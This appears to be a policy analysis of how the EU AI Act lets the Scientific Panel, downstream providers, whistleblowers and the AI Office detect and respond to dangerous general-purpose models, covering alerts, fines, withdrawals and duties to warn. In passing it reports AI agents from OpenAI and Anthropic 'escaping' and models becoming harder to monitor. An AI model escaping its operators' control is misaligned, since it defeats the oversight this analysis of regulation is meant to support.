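Under Article 68 of the AI Act, the panel helps the Office enforce the rules on general-purpose models. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, the panel helps develop ways to test models, advises on which ones have systemic risk, supports national authorities that ask for help, and alerts the Office to possible dangers.

Under Article 90, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 90* page, the panel may send an alert if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the conditions for having systemic risk. The alert must give the panel's reasons, the relevant facts and the provider's point of contact. The panel can add anything else it considers relevant, including information it has gathered itself.

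The panel's alerts are the closest thing in the Act to a warning, because the panel can send one about a model that has harmed nobody and whose provider has complied with the law. A provider reports a serious incident only after someone has suffered harm, and a complaint has to allege that a company broke the rules.

The power to alert the Office to unclassified models is useful for those the compute threshold misses. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 113* page, lawmakers intended alerts to make the Office aware of models it may need to classify, which the Commission could then designate.

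But an alert has to be about a particular model. At its October meeting, the panel discussed models that are becoming harder to monitor and AI that improves itself. Trends like these may be more dangerous than any single model, but they would be hard to present as a concrete risk from a particular one. The panel can still advise the Office about a trend, but the Office has no deadline for responding to that advice.

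### What the Office must do with an alert

The panel "may" send an alert, and the Commission "may" then use its powers to assess the matter, after informing the member states' representatives on the AI Board. A recital can't make this follow-up mandatory, although the European Commission's *Recital 163* page makes it sound automatic by referring to alerts that "trigger follow-ups, such as investigations".

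*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* limits the Office's freedom a little by requiring it to evaluate every alert and decide within two weeks whether to demand information, test the model or require measures from the provider. The two weeks start when the alert is complete. If the Office asks for more information, the alert counts as incomplete until the answer arrives, and the regulation doesn't limit how often the Office can ask.

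If the Office decides not to act, it closes the alert. The regulation doesn't require it to give the panel reasons, although it must explain itself when it refuses the panel's requests for documents. It has to inform the Board before it acts on an alert, but not when it closes one. The member states might therefore never hear about an alert, even if a majority of the panel had warned that a model helps people make pathogens.

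The public might not hear about an alert either. The panel's secretariat has to publish the panel's "opinions or recommendations" unless they contain confidential information, but it is unclear whether an alert counts as either. The experts have also promised to keep confidential what they learn through the panel, so they couldn't simply take a closed alert to a newspaper.

The Commission has good reason to want some discretion, because an alert can be wrong and the Office has few people to follow it up. If the Office had to act on every alert, the panel would in effect set its priorities. But if the Office only had to explain in writing why it closed an alert, with a copy to the Board, this would take an official perhaps a day and make an inconvenient warning much harder to ignore.

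### Who sits on the panel

The Commission appointed the panel on 1 June 2026, two months before its own enforcement powers began. The regulation allows at most 60 experts, and the European Commission (2025) chose that maximum when it invited applications. Members serve for two years and the Commission can reappoint them.

At least four-fifths of the scientific panel's members must be nationals of the EU or of Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway, and no more than three can come from any one of these countries. The European Commission's *AI Act Scientific Panel* page lists 11 people from elsewhere, which leaves room for only one more expert from countries such as the United States and the United Kingdom, where many of the people who test the most advanced models work.

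The chair is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an Irish professor at the University of Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, and the vice-chair is Nicolas Moës, a Belgian. Other members include Yoshua Bengio, Marius Hobbhahn, who co-wrote the proposal for measuring high-impact capabilities, and Maarten Herbosch, one of the lawyers who analysed whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face break-in. Most members work in universities.

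During their term, members can't work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence, and they must declare their interests publicly. The rule doesn't exclude former employees of AI companies. While the Commission was still choosing members, Tech Policy Press' *Europe's advanced AI strategy depends on a scientific panel* argued that the best experts often have some connection to industry, such as a research grant or a contract to test models. It considered these ties acceptable if enough members had none and the panel was impartial as a group. The ties may even help with early warning, because someone who has tested a company's models knows where to look for problems. But that person may also have signed a confidentiality agreement.

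The panel's independence from the Commission is less clear. Members must not take instructions from anyone, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. But the Commission appoints them, assigns them to tasks, and runs the panel's secretariat through its AI Office and in-house science service. The members also include Alessandro Abate, who appears to be the Office's lead scientific adviser. These ties matter little when an alert is about a company's carelessness, but they would matter more if it showed that the Office had overlooked a dangerous model for months.

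### What the panel has done so far

The panel's most concrete known contribution in 2026 was helping to write the autumn questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents' escapes. On 23 November, almost six months after its appointment, it held its second regular meeting, the first in person. According to the European Commission, members discussed the scope of their initial work on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, so the panel was still planning much of its work.

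No qualified alert from the panel was publicly known by early December, and the Commission's account of the November meeting doesn't mention one. This is only weak evidence that the panel hadn't issued any, since the Commission may not have to publish alerts.

By October, an alert about OpenAI or Anthropic would have added little, because the Office was already questioning both companies. The Gemini break-ins weren't yet public, so an alert about them would have been much more useful, but the experts could have sent one only if they had known about the break-ins.

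### What the panel can see

The implementing regulation gives the panel no automatic access to the notifications, Model Reports and incident reports that companies send to the Office. Unless the Office shares these, the experts have to start with published test results, research papers and their own experiments. These sources can be enough for a model anyone can use, but they reveal very little about a model that a company is still training.

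When the panel asks the Commission to demand documents from a provider, the Office has two weeks from receiving the complete request to decide. The request must show that the rapporteur, the expert in charge of the panel's task, can't complete the task without the documents.

Even if the Office agrees, only the rapporteur and the contributors to the task, normally two of them, can read what the company sends. Issuing an alert takes a majority of the whole panel, or 31 votes if all 60 seats are filled. If the decisive evidence is in the company's files, most of the experts would have to vote on evidence they can't see. The Office could reduce this problem by giving every member without a conflict of interest a summary that leaves out trade secrets and dangerous details.

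The rules also make it harder for experts to follow up their own suspicions. Any member can start preparing an alert at any time, but only a rapporteur can ask for documents, and the Commission decides whom to appoint. The Commission also pays experts only for tasks the Office has requested. An expert who spends three weeks testing a model because something about it seems wrong isn't paid for that work. This arrangement is poorly suited to early warning, because the most valuable alert would be about something the Office hadn't thought to ask about.

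Hearings are easier to start. If three members want one, the chair may ask the secretariat to organise a hearing with outsiders to gather evidence for an alert. Companies don't have to attend, but the Commission has to publish the conclusions, so a hearing could warn the public about a danger even if the panel never sent an alert.

### From a suspicion in January to a test in May

Suppose that on 11 January an expert on the panel starts to suspect that a systemic-risk model already on the EU market can guide a beginner through making a pathogen. This example uses invented dates but real deadlines.

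| Step | Dates in the example | Legal deadline |
|---|---|---|
| The expert tests the model and drafts an alert | 11 January to 1 February | None |
| At least 31 members vote to send it | 15 February | None |
| The Office asks for more information, and the expert replies | 26 February to 5 March | None |
| The Office decides to evaluate the model | 19 March | Two weeks from the complete alert |
| The Office consults the Board and chooses testers | 19 March to 9 April | None |
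| The Commission requests access, and the provider gives it | 9 to 23 April | The Commission sets one in its request |
| The testers finish | 28 May | None |

The Office would have a result about four and a half months after the expert became suspicious. The law fixes the length of only one step, the Office's decision, and even that took 32 days because the Office asked for more information. By the end of May, the provider might already have replaced the model.

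It would take even longer if the expert first asked for the provider's own test results. The Commission would have to appoint her as rapporteur, 20 members would have to support the request, and the Office could take two weeks to approve it. The provider would then need time to answer. She would probably do better to send the alert with the evidence she has, since the Office can demand the documents itself.

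The process could also be much faster. The panel's rules of procedure have to cover voting by silence, in which a proposal passes unless members object by a deadline, and the panel might be able to use this for an urgent alert. The Office could decide in a day and consult the Board in writing. If everyone hurried, testing could start in early February, which the law allows but doesn't require.

### Companies that build on a model

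Companies that build products on someone else's model, which the Act calls downstream providers, often see how the model behaves with thousands of real users. Article 89(2) gives them the right to complain to the AI Office that the model's provider has broken the Act (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 89 Monitoring Actions*).

The Commission published a form for these complaints on 31 July 2026. According to the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), a complaint can concern any of the model provider's duties under Articles 53 to 55, including the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks. The complaining company has to identify itself and explain the alleged infringement. The Commission promises to handle complaints confidentially but sets no deadline for dealing with them.

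Suppose a company sells a chemistry tutor built on another company's model, and after an update the tutor starts explaining how to make nerve agents. The seller could complain to the AI Office that the model's provider hadn't properly assessed the risks of the update. But PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* reports that the provider can get access to the file when it defends itself, and that the Commission keeps personal data from the file for ten years after closing it. A small company that depends on the provider would probably rather phone the provider and say nothing to the Office.

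That might get the model fixed sooner, but the Office wouldn't learn about the problem or be able to check whether other models had it too. A short confidential form that let these companies report dangerous behaviour without accusing anyone of an infringement would suit them better.

### People who work for a provider

Employees may know about a dangerous test result months before anyone outside the company. At the end of November 2025, the Commission launched an online tool that lets them tell the AI Office. Contractors, shareholders and managers can also use the tool (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). People at the outside laboratory testing Gemini could therefore probably have used it to report the break-ins.

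The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* page describes a secure inbox where whistleblowers can send documents and answer the AI Office's questions while staying anonymous. This makes the tool more useful than an anonymous letter, because officials can ask which test an engineer means or where to find the results.

The Office confirms that it has received a report within seven working days and says within 14 whether it can handle the case. It then has three months, or six in exceptional cases, to tell the whistleblower what it has done. This timetable is reasonable for a complaint about missing paperwork but much too slow for a warning about a model that the company will release next week, although the Office can act sooner.

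Since 2 August 2026, the EU's Whistleblowing Directive has also protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, the Directive forbids employers to dismiss, demote or otherwise punish someone for a report. An employer that does so after a report has to prove that it had another reason. Whistleblowers who turn out to be wrong are still protected, as long as they had good reason to believe what they reported.

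The protection applies only if EU law governs the working relationship. An engineer in San Francisco with an American contract can use the tool, but she can't rely on the Directive if her employer identifies her, which may not be difficult if only six people saw the test result. Member states also have to put the Directive into national law, and the Commission found in 2024 that several hadn't done so properly.

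The Directive protects only reports of breaches, not of dangers in general. An engineer who believes that her company is ignoring a serious risk from a released model can report a possible breach of Article 55. If the company uses the model only internally, it is unclear whether the Directive protects her, even though some of the earliest warnings would come at that stage.

The Directive protects whistleblowers who go straight to the public if they reasonably believe there is an imminent danger to the public interest, such as a risk of physical harm. It can also protect those who go public after reporting the problem, if the authorities haven't acted properly within three months. National laws differ on this, so someone who plans to speak to a journalist needs a lawyer first.

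### Outside researchers and the public

Researchers who don't work for a provider have no formal channel for reporting a dangerous model. The European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* is open to anyone, but it covers only AI systems that the Office supervises. It expressly excludes complaints about providers' duties under Articles 53 to 55. A researcher could use the tool to report a provider's own chatbot that seemed to break the rules for AI systems, but not to report the provider for failing to assess the risks of the underlying model.

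The researchers who exposed the RubyGems case published their findings, so the Office could read them. Article 89(1) allows the Office to monitor whether providers follow the Act, but it doesn't specify what the Office has to read or how often. The Office does follow the field. In November, according to Uuk, it presented a review of new AI capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research to the Advisory Forum, a body of outside stakeholders.

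A researcher who wants a response would probably do best to contact a member of the Scientific Panel. The panel can use outside evidence in an alert, and three interested members can ask for a hearing. But this route favours people who already know one of the 60 experts. Without changing the Act, the Commission could open the existing complaints tool to reports about models and pass the credible ones to the panel.

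## What can the AI Office do about a danger, and whom must it tell?

If the AI Office finds that a model is dangerous, the Commission can require the provider to make it safer or take it off the EU market. That won't always be enough, because criminals can attack a European hospital with a model that nobody sells in Europe. The hospital would need a warning, but the Act is much clearer about the Commission's powers over providers than about its duties to warn anyone else.

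### What the Commission can require

Under Article 93, as it stands on the European Commission's *Article 93* page, the Commission may "request" a provider to do any of the following:

- comply with its obligations under Articles 53 and 54
- reduce a systemic risk
- restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it

"Request" sounds milder than it is, because the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to comply.

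The Commission can order providers to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and, for providers outside the EU, the appointment of a representative inside it. This power doesn't extend to Article 55, which contains the extra duties for systemic-risk models. If a provider hasn't protected its model against theft, the Commission can fine it but can't use this power to make it improve its security.

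The Commission could instead require better security to reduce a systemic risk, but only after an evaluation under Article 92 has given rise to "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk at EU level. This power suits early warning well because the provider needn't have broken any rule and nobody needs to have been harmed. But a company's own admission that its agents keep escaping wouldn't be enough, because the concern has to come from an official evaluation. No such evaluation is publicly known, so the Commission probably couldn't have used this power yet.

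Article 93 sets no such condition for taking a model off the market. Read literally, it lets the Commission demand a withdrawal without testing the model, but requires a test before the Commission can demand a better filter. A court might well overturn such a withdrawal, because EU law requires measures to be proportionate and the provider could argue that a filter would have been enough.

A restriction can also be much narrower than a ban. Cornelißen notes that it could make certain versions or functions unavailable in the EU. For example, the Commission might let a company keep selling a model as a chatbot but not as an agent that can run programs on other computers.

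### Commitments and the right to be heard

The Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider before it requests a measure. If the provider of a systemic-risk model offers safeguards during the dialogue, the Commission can make them binding and close the case. Christoph compares this with EU competition law, where companies can end an investigation by promising to change their behaviour, without a finding that they broke the law. He thinks this procedure could become a powerful tool if the Office uses it early and openly. If the Office settles for vague assurances, he expects providers to conclude that it is reluctant to confront them.

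A company that accepts it has a problem could also commit to new safeguards within days, because Article 93 doesn't expressly require an evaluation before a provider offers commitments.

The rules on commitments are stricter for AI systems than for models. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lets the Office reopen a case about a system if the facts change, the company breaks its commitment or the information it gave turns out to be wrong. The Office must also publish the decision. Article 93, which covers models, contains neither rule, although a model can gain new abilities within weeks of a settlement. Breaking a binding commitment also isn't a listed ground for fining a model's provider. To impose a fine, the Commission would have to treat the breach as an infringement of the Act, or formally request the same safeguard and fine the provider if it refused.

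Article 94 gives providers of models the procedural rights in Article 18 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2019), the general law on policing products. The Commission must state its exact reasons for a measure and tell the provider how to challenge it. Before it takes a measure, such as restricting a model, it must normally give the provider at least ten working days to respond. In an urgent case involving health, safety or another public interest, it can act first and hear the provider afterwards.

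### How large a fine can be

According to the European Commission's *Article 101* page, a provider can be fined if it intentionally or negligently infringes the Act, fails to answer a request for information properly, refuses a measure under Article 93 or refuses access for an evaluation. The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher.

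A provider with a turnover of €30 billion could therefore face a fine of up to €900 million. For a provider with a turnover of €200 million, 3% is only €6 million, so the maximum is €15 million, or 7.5% of its turnover. The two limits are equal at a turnover of €500 million.

These fines are large for an established company, though their maximum is lower than the 6% under the Digital Services Act and the 4% under EU data protection law. Christoph calculates that Alphabet, Google's parent company, could be fined more than €9 billion. A young AI developer is harder to deter, because it may have billions from investors and almost no turnover. Its maximum fine would be €15 million, which could be less than the cost of training one large model.

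A fine also takes time. The Commission must first send the provider its preliminary findings and let it respond. The Commission must also consider how serious the infringement was, how long it lasted, and any commitments the provider made, including under the Code of Practice. The Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

If a company refuses to fix a dangerous model, a daily penalty would put more pressure on it than a single fine. For AI systems, the Omnibus allows daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover, which is about €4.1 million a day for a company with an annual turnover of €30 billion. Article 101 mentions periodic penalties in passing, but for models it gives the Commission only the power to impose fines.

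### What a withdrawal can achieve

Most leading models run on the provider's own computers, and customers reach them over the internet. If the Commission had such a model withdrawn, the provider could block European customers within hours. The US government's suspension of Anthropic's models in June showed how quickly access can end. But the US order applied worldwide, whereas Article 93 concerns the EU market, so people elsewhere could keep using the model. A European criminal could also disguise his location or rent a computer abroad.

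A withdrawal therefore works best when the danger is to a model's own users, such as when a chatbot gives lethal medical advice. It does little to protect European power stations from a model that helps people break into them, because the attackers can use the model from outside Europe.

With an open-weight model, which anyone can download, the Commission could have the provider remove the files from its website and stop offering the model to EU customers. European companies that build on the model might also stop using it, to avoid selling products based on a withdrawn model. But neither the provider nor the Commission can delete the copies people already have, and taking the model off the legal market won't deter someone who wants to use it for an attack.

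Threatening to withdraw a model from the European market could achieve more than withdrawing it. Companies can't easily avoid the Act by moving their operations abroad, because it also covers foreign providers (Oxford Law Blogs, 2025). A provider that wants to keep its European customers may find it cheaper to fix the model for everyone than to maintain a separate European version. The threat wouldn't work on a provider that has few customers in Europe, or on one that has already released the model's weights and moved on to its next model.

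Withdrawing a model would also hurt Europeans who use it to defend against cyberattacks. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by 10 September and was testing both, according to Cornelißen. If the Commission took such a model off the market because it was too good at finding security flaws, European hospitals and banks could lose the chance to find those flaws before attackers did.

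### Whom the Office must tell

When withdrawing a model can't stop a danger, the people at risk need to know about it. The rules on sharing information are spread across the Act, the Omnibus and older product law.

| Recipient | What the Office passes on | Duty or choice | Does it cover models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Board | Its requests, evaluations and measures under Articles 91 to 94 | Duty, perhaps only after a qualified alert | Yes |
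| AI Board | Fines | "As appropriate" | Yes |
| National authorities | Information they need to judge a high-risk AI system | Duty, within 30 days of a reasoned request | Only where relevant to the system |
| National authorities | Serious incidents involving high-risk systems, and plans to restrict or recall a system | Duty | No |
| Scientific Panel | Documents from providers | Choice | Yes |
| The public | The list of systemic-risk models | Duty | Yes, but without their dangers |
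| The public | Decisions on commitments and infringements | Duty | No |
| The public | Information that helps to protect end-users | Duty, but the Office decides what is relevant | No |
| Foreign regulators | Confidential information | Choice, and only under a confidentiality agreement | Yes |

None of these rules obliges the Office to warn governments or the public that it has found a dangerous model.

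The duty to inform the Board comes closest to a warning for governments. The Board has one representative from each member state, and the Office attends its meetings without a vote, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 65*. The Office must inform the Board of "any measure" it takes under its main powers. But this requirement appears in a paragraph about qualified alerts, reproduced in SpringLex's *Article 90 Alerts of systemic risks by the scientific panel* (2024), so the Commission could argue that it applies only after an alert. The duty also covers the Office's actions but not its findings. The Office could meet it by telling the Board that it had asked a provider for documents, without adding that it did so because the provider's model could shut down a power grid.

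Under Article 66, one of the Board's tasks is to give the Commission opinions on qualified alerts, which it can hardly do for alerts it hasn't heard about. This gives member states a further argument that the Office has to pass on every alert, including those it closes. Article 66 doesn't expressly require this or set a deadline.

Under Article 75, a national authority can get information about a model only if it is already investigating a high-risk AI system and couldn't get the information any other way. An authority unaware of a danger would have no reason to request information about it.

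The nearest thing to a duty to warn the public is Article 17 of the EU's 2019 product regulation, which requires market surveillance authorities to publish any information they consider relevant to protecting end-users. The Omnibus applies this requirement to the AI Office when it supervises AI systems. It also lets the Office use the regulation's corrective measures. According to a European Parliament summary, these include alerting the public during a recall and alerting users at risk.

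This could help if the danger is from a provider's own chatbot. For example, the Office could order the company to tell its customers that an update had made the chatbot unsafe. But the Office decides what is relevant, and the rule protects the chatbot's users. Those users probably don't include the staff of a power station that criminals are attacking with the underlying model.

### What confidentiality allows

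Article 78 of the Act requires the Commission to keep confidential what it learns in its work. The rule protects trade secrets and source code in particular, as well as investigations, public security and legal proceedings (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 78*). An official who published a company's test results could break this rule, even if the results were alarming.

Under Article 78(4), the confidentiality rules don't affect the rights or obligations of the Commission and member states to exchange information and spread warnings. The Commission therefore can't claim that Article 78 forbids every warning. But Article 78(4) only preserves rights and obligations that exist elsewhere, and no other article creates an obligation to warn about models.

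The AI Office could often give a useful warning without revealing secrets. For example, it could tell energy companies that a model can now exploit a certain kind of control software, and that they should update it this week, without naming the model or describing how it works. Such a warning could also help attackers by showing them where to look. That is a good reason to wait for a fix before warning the public, but the Office should warn national authorities and software makers before then.

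Confidentiality could also make slow dangers harder to notice. Authorities must delete data as soon as they no longer need it for its original purpose. If five companies each report a strange but harmless event in different years, officials might see the pattern only by comparing all five reports.

The Commission may share confidential information with foreign regulators that have signed a suitable confidentiality agreement. A government institute that tests models but doesn't regulate them, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, might not qualify.

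### What the founding decision adds

The AI Office predates the Act. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) created it and listed its tasks, some of which bear directly on early warning. The Office must monitor the emergence of unforeseen risks from general-purpose models, including by responding to the Scientific Panel's alerts. It must also help national authorities exchange information about prohibited practices and high-risk systems.

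Article 5 is the closest the decision comes to a duty to warn. It requires the Office to support other Commission departments, among other things "to raise awareness about emerging risks". If the Office learned that a model could design a pathogen, Article 5 would give it a good reason to tell the Commission's health department, but wouldn't require it to tell the French health ministry or the public. The decision also requires the Office to cooperate with national authorities, but doesn't specify what it has to tell them or when.

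A government might argue that the Commission shouldn't withhold a serious warning, because the EU treaties' general duty of sincere cooperation requires the EU and its members to help each other carry out their tasks. But the duty is very broad, and a court would probably rule on it long after the danger had passed.

The Commission could fill much of this gap itself. The preamble to the decision that set up the Office allows the Commission to revise that decision once the Act has been adopted, and it could do so without Parliament's approval. It could require the Office to tell all 27 Board members in confidence within, say, three days of finding a serious danger, and to warn the public as soon as that would do more good than harm. Article 78(4) seems to leave room for such a rule. The Office already runs the Board's secretariat, so it would know whom to contact.

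The main risk of a duty to warn governments is false alarms. If the Office had to pass on every worrying test result, governments would soon stop reading its messages. The duty should therefore apply only when the Office considers a danger serious and credible. The Office would still have some discretion, but it would have to tell governments once it had reached that conclusion.

### What the Commission has told people

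The Commission made its strongest public statement on 11 September, when its spokesman Regnier pointed out that it could recall models. He was answering a journalist's question at the daily press briefing. Cornelißen quotes him as adding that the Act was "fully enforced" and "not just a set of rules on paper anymore". The Commission wouldn't comment on which versions of the models were available in the EU.

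This was a warning to the companies, but it was of little use to anyone else because it didn't identify who was at risk or what they should do. A hospital using one of OpenAI's models couldn't even have learned from it whether its version was affected.

The Commission has mostly confirmed individual incidents after the press asked about them, as it did with the German-language website DseWiki. It learned of the Hugging Face and Anthropic break-ins before the public did, but the companies announced them. There is no public sign that it warned other developers or national governments in the meantime, though it may have done so confidentially.

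Governments got a more regular briefing on 18 November, when the Board heard what Uuk calls a "technological stocktaking". This was probably similar to the review the Office had given the Advisory Forum two days earlier. The Board's agenda that day also included the use of AI in industry, products for small businesses, tests of self-driving vehicles and AI literacy.

Such briefings are useful because they reach officials from every member state and can describe a trend before it leads to an accident. But they depend on the meeting calendar, so a danger that the Office discovered in late November would have to wait for the next briefing in March, unless someone called the members earlier.

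Uuk reports that Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, also warned in the Financial Times that incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in often cross borders and are likely to happen again, and said the EU was raising the matter in the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. This general warning helps governments plan, but it contains no information about any particular model.

### What may hold the Commission back

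Most of the leading developers are American, and the US government has objected to EU penalties on American companies. In July the Commission fined Google $1 billion under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large online platforms. President Donald Trump responded by threatening "substantial" tariffs, The Next Web reports. McNeil (2026), in *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, reports that recent fines had annoyed him. If the US responded with tariffs to a fine of several hundred million euros on OpenAI or Anthropic, European exporters could lose far more than the company paid.

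It's hard to tell how much this has influenced the Commission. Trump's threat didn't stop it from sending formal requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic, but such requests are a small step. The Commission hasn't yet had to decide whether to fine an American developer or restrict its model.

Virkkunen has played down the differences between the two sides. At a summit in September, she said the United States was reaching the same protections through its courts and state laws, while the US government argued the opposite (Stan, 2026, *EU tech chief says AI guardrails are coming to the US anyway*). Uuk adds that after the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, EU leaders hoped a weakened Trump would be more open to global rules. This might make enforcement easier, but Trump can still threaten tariffs.

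The Commission's own aims may matter as much as pressure from Washington. The founding decision requires the Office to support the "accelerated development, roll-out and use" of trustworthy AI and to contribute to economic growth. It also places the Office inside the directorate-general for digital policy, under its annual management plan. An official who wanted to warn hospitals about a popular model would need support from superiors who are also responsible for getting hospitals to use AI.

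The Commission can argue that the two roles support each other, because people won't use AI they don't trust, and over several years that is probably true. But in the short term, a warning about a leading model could frighten customers away, and the officials who would lose out work in the same building as those who would issue it.

Two other EU bodies, the European Data Protection Board and the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, are pushing the Commission for strong enforcement, according to WSGR. The EU tells its critics that the Act is powerful enough because it makes companies assess and reduce risks under threat of huge fines or even bans, according to AFP's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (2026).

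Regnier's phrase "fully enforced" is an overstatement, however, and "fully enforceable" would have been accurate. The Commission has the powers, but by early December it wasn't publicly known to have used them to evaluate a model, require a safeguard or impose a fine.

This slow start isn't necessarily due to politics. Christoph notes that the Commission opened proceedings against X, formerly Twitter, within months of the Digital Services Act's rules taking effect, but that none of its early cases under the Act led to a fine in the first year. If the Commission opens a case against OpenAI or Anthropic this winter, as Bloomberg's sources expect, it will have moved about as fast as it did then.

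Tariffs and divided loyalties better explain a delayed fine or recall than a failure to warn. A confidential warning to 27 governments about a danger to their power stations takes no money from an American company and removes no product from the market. The US government would probably want the same warning.
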